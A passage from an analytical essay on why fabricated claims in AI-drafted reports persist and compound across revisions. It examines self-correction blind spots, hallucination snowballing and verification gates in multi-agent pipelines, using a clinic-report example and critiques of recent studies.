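Hard replacements are better evidence about fabricated claims than soft replacements, because fabricated claims are usually plausible, while a soft replacement can produce an odd word that no informed writer would have used. With hard replacements, GPT-4o kept the false name about 23 times as often as it restored the true one.

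Even 2.3% is probably too optimistic for the clinic report. The planted errors concerned facts from Wikipedia, which models see many times in training. If the model had reliably memorized the clinic survey, it would most likely have written 29% in the first draft. Models tend to invent claims where they lack knowledge, so they usually can't correct those claims from memory. Sometimes a model picks an unlikely wrong word by chance and would choose the right one on a second attempt, and a stronger model may have learned facts that the drafting model didn't. But a stronger model won't help with a number that appears only in one regional survey.

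Some systems can look for new evidence while they revise. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked research agents with web search to reflect on their reports and revise them, without saying what was wrong. They measured sources for four agents on three sets of questions, and citation faithfulness fell after the revision in all 12 combinations. The share of all claims with a supporting source rose in only one, by 0.3 points. These results show that access to a search engine isn't enough to make a revision find support for the claims that lack it. They don't show that the reports became less true, because lost citations account for part of the decline.

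Correct information in the context does not always displace a false claim. Liu's writers received accurate accounts throughout, although false ones outnumbered them by three to one. After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models had been reading earlier generated articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they had read outside accounts instead. But only 14 articles in the first group endorsed the claim outright, compared with 22 in the second. The models had moved towards reporting what others said, as in "Most community posts place the event in Houston". A writer that cannot settle a dispute may reasonably report both sides, but the next writer can still use the false detail.

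### Faithful editing and removing errors

Developers want a model that changes only what the user asked it to change. But if the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, making it more faithful to the draft preserves more of both. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, five of them false. A reviser that loses a random 10% of claims leaves, on average, 85.5 true claims and 4.5 false ones. One that loses a random 1% leaves about 94 true claims and 4.95 false ones. In both cases, 5% of the remaining claims are false. The second reviser is still better, since it keeps over eight more true claims and only about half a false claim more, but its output shouldn't be expected to be more accurate than the draft.

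When Li and colleagues added an instruction to use only the given text and no "interior knowledge", the rate of silent corrections in summaries fell by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A lawyer summarising a witness statement would want that instruction, because the witness's mistakes are part of the evidence. But when a model revises a report it drafted from memory, the same instruction removes one of the few ways it could correct a known falsehood.

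The conflict is over changes the model makes without telling the user. A model could leave the 43% in the text, as the user asked, and add a separate note that the draft gives no source for it. To do this, the model only has to look for a source in the draft, which is easier than knowing the true figure. The next section covers whether models reliably find errors when asked to check.

### Survival over several revisions

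People often hope that a false claim will come out sooner or later if the text goes through enough drafts. Let *d* be the chance that a revision removes the claim, for whatever reason. If *d* is the same every time and each revision is independent of the others, the survival probability after *n* revisions is

$$S(n) = (1-d)^n$$

If each revision has a 20% chance of removing a false claim (*d* = 0.2), the claim has an 80% chance of surviving one revision, a 33% chance (0.8^5) of surviving five, and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

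But false claims differ in how easy they are to remove. Now let half of them have *d* = 0.4, perhaps because they contradict something that the model knows, and let the other half have *d* = 0. The average removal rate at the first revision is still 20%, so an editor who looked only at that revision couldn't tell the two situations apart. After five revisions, the share that survives is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1)^5 \approx 0.54$$

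| Revisions | Survival if every claim has *d* = 0.2 | Survival if half have *d* = 0.4 and half have *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

Revision removes the easy claims first, so hard ones make up more and more of what remains. By the fifth revision, the chance of removing a remaining claim has fallen from 20% to under 5%. The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard claims. For *n* greater than 1, the curve (1 − *d*)^*n* bends upwards, so the average survival of a varied group is always higher than the formula gives for the group's average *d*. Anyone who measures the removal rate once and extrapolates will therefore overestimate how many claims later revisions will remove.

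No study has measured survival rates for fabricated claims in ordinary reports, so these values of *d* are only illustrations. Laban and colleagues offer a rough comparison for document content in general. If every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would have fallen from 96.8% after one pair to about 72% after ten, but it fell only to 80.9%. GPT-5.4's score would have fallen from 94.3% to about 56%, but it fell only to 71.5%. Losses slowed, as they would if some content were much more fragile than the rest. They may also have slowed because the test often repeated the same edits, and a repeated edit may do little further harm to something it has already damaged.

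The claims that matter most to a text may also be the hardest to lose. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's summaries kept 19% of all the plausible false names, but 59% of those that were central to the text. The researchers defined central names as those that appeared in a model's summary of the same text, so this result is partly circular. But the circularity also means that a detail that gets through one summary is likely to get through another, so successive summaries are far from independent tests.

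This is why repeated passes with the same blind spots add little. In the mixed example, a sixth revision of the same kind, such as another request to tighten the prose, would lower survival from 54% to 52%. A different kind of check, such as comparing the draft with the clinic survey, would lower it to 38% if it had a 30% chance of catching each remaining claim, including those the reviser never removes.

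In the clinic report, the invented quotation was easy to drop, but the 43% figure is the main finding. A request for a more urgent tone makes the model more likely to move it to the top, and an executive summary has to include it. Its *d* is probably close to zero for all three revisions, so the average rate for false claims would poorly predict whether it survives.

### When the user repeats the figure

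Before the third draft, the user might write, "Make it more urgent, and open with the fact that 43% of clinics still use paper." The user knows nothing about clinics beyond what the first draft said, but the figure now appears in both the model's draft and the user's request. The model cannot detect that the user got it from the draft. The user, in turn, may take the figure's prominent place in the next draft as confirmation from the model.

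The user now explicitly asks the model to keep the figure, and the user's message looks like the new evidence that the revision would otherwise lack. The user also states the figure in passing, while asking for something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that a small model, Minerva-7B, would correct a falsehood when asked about it but accept the same falsehood when a prompt merely assumed it. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that false numbers were among the more dangerous assumptions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 52% of the false-data premises in at least one version of the request, compared with 28% of those that credited the wrong person with something.

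A later draft may even falsely attribute the figure to a source. When Madiraju attached invented premises to questions about a passage, some models introduced these premises with "The passage states", although the passage did not contain them. In the clinic report, the equivalent would be a third draft with the sentence "survey data show that 43% of clinics still use paper".

If the user asked "Where does the 43% come from?", the model would be more likely to admit that it has no source. The instruction to open with the figure makes that admission less likely, and this effect can last beyond the third draft. If the conversation continues, the instruction stays in the context, so when the model writes the executive summary, it also reads a message in which the user calls the 43% a fact.

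## Why a model misses errors in its own draft

A user who doubts the clinic report might write, "Check this for factual errors and fix them." This lets the model change the content, but the check can still fail in three ways. The model may lack information about the true share of clinics that use paper. It may have enough information to question the figure but fail to apply it to text it wrote itself. Or it may detect the problem and replace 43% with 38%, which is also wrong. Only a source can supply missing information, but a different prompt or a new conversation might be enough if the model already has the information it needs.

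### Missing knowledge

Without outside evidence, a model can compare a claim only with what it learned in training and with the rest of the draft. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo could use its training to classify sentences as true or false. The model caught 58.2% of its own false sentences when it reasoned step by step, but only 21.9% when it didn't. The paper concludes that this kind of check works if the model's parameters hold enough knowledge. Current models' parameters hold far more knowledge than GPT-3.5's did, but they probably don't cover the clinic survey.

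*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that asking models about their own hallucinations worked much worse on long texts than on short quiz answers, although a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did substantially better than one with 8 billion. Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures, because probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, could detect hallucinations that the model did not report when asked.

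Comparing a claim with the rest of the draft can also fail, because it reveals an error only if the error leaves evidence in the text, such as a false equation or an unexplained number. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined wrong solutions to maths problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. One solution without a false equation multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and made no other mistakes. The paper presents this as a limit of its own method, not as proof that no self-check could do better.

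In the clinic report, the executive summary says that 344 of the region's 800 clinics use paper. That count was derived from the erroneous 43% figure, so a model that checks the arithmetic will find that 344 divided by 800 is exactly 43%, which makes the original error look better supported.

### The same error in two places

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to catch it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3, and the model replies that the answer is 2. In the other, the software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Many models then stop without correcting the error.

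Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own output})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Each P is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well in both versions and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own output. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own output, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 0.57.

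The easiest of the three task sets had 286 questions that involved adding one to a number, identifying neighbouring letters of the alphabet or choosing the larger of two numbers. Another had 1,313 school-level word problems, with reasoning errors inserted by GPT-4.1. The hardest had 448 maths solutions containing errors that language models had made themselves. The table gives average accuracy for the open models.

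| Tasks | Error in user's message | Error in own output | Own output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors in harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. It was lower for the two Claude models Tsui tested, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four open models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects.

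Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word supplies no facts, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But every item in the test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon something true. Tsui also inserted the word into the model's own output, which is different from a user typing it and which most closed models don't allow.

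Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets Tsui examined, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 correction words per example. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. A little of that drop is an artefact of the formula, because the model got worse at correcting users' errors, from 65% to 56% on the word problems.

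In another experiment, Tsui calculated how the model's internal numbers differed, on average, between an error in the user's message and the same error in the model's output, then subtracted that difference while the model processed its own error. On the word problems, this raised the Llama model's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The label that marks text as the model's own is therefore one cause of the failure, but accuracy was still far below the 65% for users' errors after the label's effect was removed.

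The result carries over only weakly to invented facts. Tsui took factual errors that two small models had made and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 errors and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of 130. The models had the knowledge to catch the errors they corrected, but had left them in their own output. They most likely missed most of the rest because they lacked the knowledge, although the test can't prove this. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

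The model in the experiment also continues straight on from its own error without being asked to check anything, whereas in the clinic case the user's request to check the report starts a new turn. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, so an ordinary request to check may already remove part of the blind spot.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

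Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot arises when the effect of an error doesn't fade as the model writes on. They represent the model's internal state after token *t* as a list of numbers, *h*ₜ. A matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over *T* tokens:

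$$F = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

The *spectral radius* of this matrix, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions. If ρ is below 1, applying the matrix repeatedly shrinks any disturbance towards zero. According to the main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. Intuitively, a persistent error shifts the model's later predictions towards the wrong continuation, until the model gives it at least as much probability as the right one.

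The theorem assumes that each step can magnify a change only by a limited factor, that each state equals the previous state plus an update, and that one eigenvalue is larger than all the others. The theory predicts that training on error-free examples produces a blind spot and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, can remove it. It also predicts that a word such as "Wait" works if κ, the relative size of its effect on the internal state, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). It predicts the same rule for image generators that work token by token. Petrova and Vejsiu report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and a ρ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

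The theory doesn't explain why "Wait" works. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in that range, but it is the only range in which their main theorem allows a blind spot. Their calculation for "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, where the theorem allows no blind spot. Their proof ends with the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold. The paper also gives a blind spot of 64.5% for its four text models before any remedy, but their individual rates average about 36%.

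A more basic objection is that the theory treats a user's error as text but the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state, while in Tsui's experiment both errors are text with the same wording. The assumption about states is also doubtful, because in a transformer, the usual design for language models, the additive updates run from layer to layer, not from one token to the next. The theory correctly predicts that reasoning models have smaller blind spots, but Tsui had already measured this.

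### Errors found but badly repaired

A model that finds an error still needs something to replace it with. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning and then reconsider their answers. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell which were wrong, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

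The researchers then told the models which answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. The models corrected between 17% and 41% of them. Each question had four options, so guessing among the remaining three would correct 33% on average. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than guessing. Tao and colleagues report that models from the GPT-5 series also don't reliably improve through reflection.

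They argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer unless it brings in outside information. But their human participants improved from 83% to 88% when they reconsidered their answers with no new information. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the models' failure on reasoning problems, where the answer follows from the question. Missing information explains the clinic figure much better, since a person couldn't work out the true share by rereading the report either.

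*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that when a system flagged a value without supplying the right one, only 46% of the values the model then regenerated were correct. According to the paper, the model picked another wrong value because it had never learned the right one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined answers that models changed when asked to review their own work. In six combinations of model and test, 65% to 89% of the changed answers were wrong. These figures include accidental changes, since the researchers counted any new answer as a detected error.

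Most of those answers were already wrong before the change, so accuracy fell only slightly. The harm to a report is harder to see. If the check replaces a false figure of 43% with a false figure of 38%, the number of false claims stays the same, but the user now thinks the model has corrected the figure.

### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has a model draft, criticise and rewrite in a loop. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Madaan and colleagues reported gains, but Jie Huang and colleagues found later in 2023 that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. Both results can hold, because a model can improve a clumsy paragraph without learning any facts it lacked.

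Newer reasoning models reason at length before they answer, often writing phrases such as "but wait". On Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than users' errors. Adding "Wait" to the output of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, raised its accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's 91%. Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning, had the blind spot when reasoning was switched off. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to current models that reason before answering.

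When reasoning models check an answer, they usually leave it unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight of them on maths problems and found that over 90% of reflections confirmed an existing answer, while usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Many first answers were already right, so confirming them was often appropriate. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful.

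Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied factual claims using questions about internet technical standards. Chains of reasoning that ended in a false answer about correct material contained 9.3 explicit reflections on average, compared with 4.4 in chains that ended correctly. Phrases such as "but wait" were also about twice as common. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces false claims, but these counts alone don't establish that, because a model that lacks the answer will probably both reflect more and make more mistakes.

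Their editing experiment is better evidence that false claims are hard to correct. The researchers changed the text of the model's reasoning at chosen points and let the model continue. It accepted 71.8% of the edits but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. The researchers had kept only errors that recurred when the model answered the same question several times, so ordinary errors may be easier to reverse.

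In another part of the audit, each question contained about three false statements. Even in the chains that ended in a false answer, the model corrected or rejected 74% of these statements. It then sometimes made up new facts that fitted the question's false assumptions. A model checking the clinic report could delete the 43% figure but keep the argument that paper is widespread, and invent something else to support it.

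Stronger models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. The paper suggests that a strong model makes fewer shallow mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to fix.

### A draft in a fresh session

If the model overlooks errors because the draft is its own, pasting the report into a new conversation should remove the blind spot that Tsui describes. The draft then appears in the user's message, without the label that marks it as the model's own, as in the version of Tsui's test where models did well.

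*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), Song planted 150 errors in them, and the same model reviewed them. It found 48% of the factual errors in a fresh session and 50% in a single review with the full original history. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, the fresh session got 28.6% and the single review 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

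The evidence is limited. Song's first version reported an advantage over a single review, but the corrected version excludes a set of results Song couldn't verify, and the remaining records don't include the model's raw output. Still, the result makes sense if a request to check already removes much of the blind spot. The planted errors were probably easier to catch than invented ones, since the model had written the original text and may have known many of the correct facts, but it still missed about half of the factual errors.

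A separate reviewer can also be too quick to reject a draft. Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems, then gave a reviewer each problem and the end of its solution, and the reviewer had to accept or reject the solution. Flash-Lite could then revise any solution that was rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejections that led to a repair | Final accuracy (52% without review) |
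|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 15% | 58% |
| A model from another developer | 56% | 2% | 43% | 64% |

The same model caught many of its errors, but it also rejected so many right answers that its verdicts were of little use. Its six-point gain could be chance. The mistaken rejections did little harm, mainly because the solver usually kept its answer. In three cases it changed a right answer, each time to a wrong one. The experiment was a small pilot, and rates for maths problems may not apply to reports. If they did, a report with 95 true claims and 5 false ones would get about 37 flags, only 4 of them on false claims.

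None of this gives the model knowledge it lacks. A fresh session uses the same parameters, so the model knows no more about clinics. It also loses any sign in the original conversation that the 43% was a guess. In either session, the model can report that the figure is unsupported, but it needs the survey to correct 43% to 29%.

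## How one false claim produces others

In the clinic report, the invented 43% led to a second false claim in the executive summary, a count of 344 clinics. The true share, 29%, would have given 232.

If the 43% had only stayed in the text, which is called *persistence*, the number of false claims would not have changed. *Compounding* occurs when errors derived from a false claim increase that number. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for both in medical consultations by recording when an unsupported claim first appears, whether it persists or contaminates later reasoning, and whether the final diagnosis depends on it.

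Suppose that each revision removes a false claim with probability *d*, and that each false claim gives rise to *r* derived errors on average. Leaving new errors aside, the expected number of false claims after *n* revisions is

$$F_n = F_0\,(1 - d + r)^n$$

The survival formula given earlier covers only the original claims, while this one also includes the false claims the model derives from them. The total grows whenever *r* is larger than *d*. With *d* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, two false claims become about seven after five revisions, although each of the original two has only a 33% chance of surviving. The number of false claims can therefore rise even as the original ones disappear. Nobody has measured *r* for ordinary reports, and it can't stay constant for long, because a text can hold only a limited number of claims derived from one figure.

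### False answers and false reasons

The term "hallucination snowballing" comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a certain number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university (none had)
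- whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights (never possible)

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. GPT-3.5 got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. Both models justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

The researchers then asked each model about its false justifications in a new session, with questions such as "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The conference version, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognised 94%. The models therefore wrote most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

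The correct answer to these follow-up questions was almost always "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well without knowing anything. This tendency might explain some of the result on primes, where the models had also wrongly said "no" to the original question. It is less likely to explain the results on senators and flights, where they had wrongly said "yes".

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when the model states its answer first and the problem needs more steps of computation than the model can perform before it writes a word. The model then has to guess, and once "No" is in the context, any coherent continuation has to support it. When "Let's think step by step" was added to the question, the models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions, which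 supports this explanation. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Making word choice more random did not help, and neither did beam search, which keeps several possible continuations as it generates text.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens in open-ended writing, but they did not test it. A report with its conclusion at the top meets the first condition. If the executive summary opens with "Paper is holding the region's clinics back", the model has to give reasons in the sentences below it, and it may invent an audit that found the cause to be the cost of software.

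The model might identify an invented audit as doubtful if someone asked about it separately, just as GPT-4 could redo the multiplication. The 344 is different because the calculation behind it is correct and only its premise is false. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a test of conversations about images, calls claims that follow logically from a false premise "derived hallucinations". One of its questions is why an object is running, although the picture doesn't contain that object. The next question refers to the object only as "it", the last asks the model to draw further inferences, and each answer can follow sensibly from the one before.

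### When the context already contains mistakes

Earlier mistakes might also make unrelated mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

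Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue its context in the most likely way, so a model whose context is full of mistakes is likely to make another.

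The experiment counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An error carried forward from an earlier turn therefore didn't count as another mistake. The extra mistakes were new ones that don't follow logically from the earlier ones, which makes them harder to trace because no chain of inference leads back to their cause.

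Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the history helped, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was. But a model revising a report can't ignore what it wrote earlier, and it often has only the draft to work from, whereas the running-total task kept everything needed to recompute the answer in the context.

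The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family could maintain a counter but not a running total. The paper attributes this to the counter requiring only adding 1, while the total required a lookup and a two-digit addition.

Evidence from prose, however, suggests that one false claim does not make later ones more likely. When Zhao and colleagues falsified the opening sentence of biographies, the continuations were no less accurate overall, and accuracy in the very next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. The continuations did contain slightly fewer facts, averaging 58.6 instead of 60.4.

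These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The running-total task repeats one operation a hundred times, so a run of errors forms a pattern the model can continue, while a biography moves from one kind of fact to another.

### How a cost figure changes a story

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, use Boeing's cost of goods sold to show how errors compound. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the first of four models, or *agents*, reports $71.2 billion. The second calculates "an 8.3% YoY [year-over-year] increase". The third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and mentions supply chain disruptions. The fourth, which has no source documents, approves the analysis as well reasoned.

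If $71.2 billion is an increase of 8.3%, the previous year's figure was 71.2/1.083, or about $65.7 billion. The true figure, $63.1 billion, is 4% lower than that. The error turned a fall in costs into a rise, and the third model produced an explanation for a rise that never happened.

Growth rates are especially sensitive to errors of this kind. If the true growth rate is *g* and someone overstates the latest figure by a proportion *e*, the calculated growth rate is

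$$g_{\text{false}} = (1+g)(1+e) - 1$$

Here *g* is −4.0% and *e* is 12.8%, which gives 8.3%. Any overstatement of more than about 4.2% would have turned the fall into a rise.

The Boeing case is an illustration, not one of the paper's measurements. In the experiments, Singh and Pawar altered dollar amounts by 15% to 40%, and the 12.8% change in the Boeing case is outside that range.

### An experiment with four agents

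Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. A Researcher took figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the analysis into 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checked the result for internal consistency. Each later agent saw only the text from the one before it. For each of 140 questions about real filings, software altered two or three figures in the Researcher's output, 346 in all. The software shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points.

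Two detectors then examined what each agent wrote. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to any sources. The other was a deterministic program that compared the numbers with reference answers, supporting evidence and the Researcher's unaltered text.

| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Deterministic checker | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
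| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection dropped most when the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios and growth rates. In the final text, the two detectors together missed 82 of the altered figures (23.7%). Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes errors harder to detect, and that this effect is almost irreversible.

A judge without sources can only assess whether a number looks plausible, which limits how much a better model helps. Singh and Pawar also gave four other models the Researcher's output, where the altered figures were easiest to see. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because it is hard to tell without looking them up whether a large company's costs are off by a fifth.

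The deterministic checker still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text, slightly more than in the Writer's version. Comparing the text with the source was therefore still enough to catch most of them. This result fits less well with Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the final text no longer contains the information needed to verify the original claim.

Some of the fall in detection may also be harmless, because a detector can't flag a figure that the Writer has cut. In a later experiment without any checks, the share of altered figures still in the text fell from 96.8% at the start to 60.7% at the end, mostly because the Writer dropped them when condensing the analysis. The 23.7% may therefore include errors that the Writer left out as well as errors that the prose disguised.

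But leaving out an altered figure doesn't necessarily remove the errors derived from it. The Writer could drop the $71.2 billion and keep the 8.3% increase. Singh and Pawar's survival rate appears to track only the altered numbers themselves, so it would count this case as a success. The experiment therefore measures persistence more directly than compounding, and it doesn't estimate how many derived errors each altered figure produced.

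Passing a text from model to model doesn't always make it less reliable. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that error scores fell along its chains of models. The section "Checking a draft against outside evidence" discusses this result.

### Checking early and checking late

In the later experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements. The first had no checks. The second had a deterministic check, which they call a *gate*, after the Reviewer. The third had a gate at each of the three handoffs, and when a gate found a wrong figure, it added a correction for the next agent.

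| | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because only one of the three systems it compares could make corrections. The final check could identify a wrong figure, but no agent came after it to change the text. It therefore couldn't lower the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is presumably just variation between runs.

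A fair test of timing would let the final check correct what it found. In the earlier experiment, the checker found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text, so if a last step had removed all of those, at most 32.9% would have survived. That is twice the 16.2% with checks at each handoff, but far below 58.4%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and slightly different rules for matching numbers. It suggests that timing may matter, but that being able to make corrections accounts for much of the reported difference.

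The gates could also compare each figure with a reference value, which few real checks can do. To do the same, a gate for the clinic report would need the clinic survey.

In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it, even though the right value was available. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. The scoring rewarded internal consistency and took no account of the sources, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

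### What the gates caught

Singh and Pawar also propose a mathematical model in which an error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. At each boundary, it escapes with a probability of one minus the gate's detection rate. The three gates detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so the predicted survival rate is

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

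They take the 89.3% escape rate at the last gate as evidence that errors are almost impossible to catch by then, and they recommend spending on the first gate. But all three detection rates seem to be shares of the original 346 figures, many of which were no longer in the text when the last gate ran. The last gate's published range of 7.5% to 13.9% also suggests this, because it is about what a sample of 346 would give, and a smaller sample would give a wider range. Dividing each rate by the share of altered figures still in the text gives a different result.

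| Gate | Altered figures still in the text | Detected, as a share of all 346 | Detected, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column assumes that each gate flagged only figures that were still there. If so, the last gate caught 43% of what remained, a lower rate than the other two, and it found few mostly because few were left. Some errors may have been harder to find in prose, but the earlier gates had also removed the ones that were easiest to match, which alone would lower the last gate's rate.

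Multiplying the three escape rates fails for the same reason. It implies that 10.6% of the altered figures would get past every gate, but Singh and Pawar found that the gates together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% got past. The later gates mostly flagged figures that the first had already flagged, and added only 1.5 percentage points to the total caught. The product also applies only to a pipeline with gates, so it can't be used to predict the 60.7% survival rate without them or to explain why a final check on a pipeline without gates would fail.

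The first gate's detection rate is also a weak reason to rely on it. The gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, but 70.2% of all the altered figures were still in the Analyst's text afterwards. The gate missed only 24.6%, so the Analyst must have kept at least 45.6% despite the correction, unless the count includes figures that the Analyst quoted as wrong. Later gates flagged many of them again, so a single early check might leave far more than 16.2%.

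A better argument for checking early, which doesn't depend on this model, is that once the Analyst has started work, anyone correcting a number also has to find everything the Analyst calculated from it.

### What a correction leaves behind

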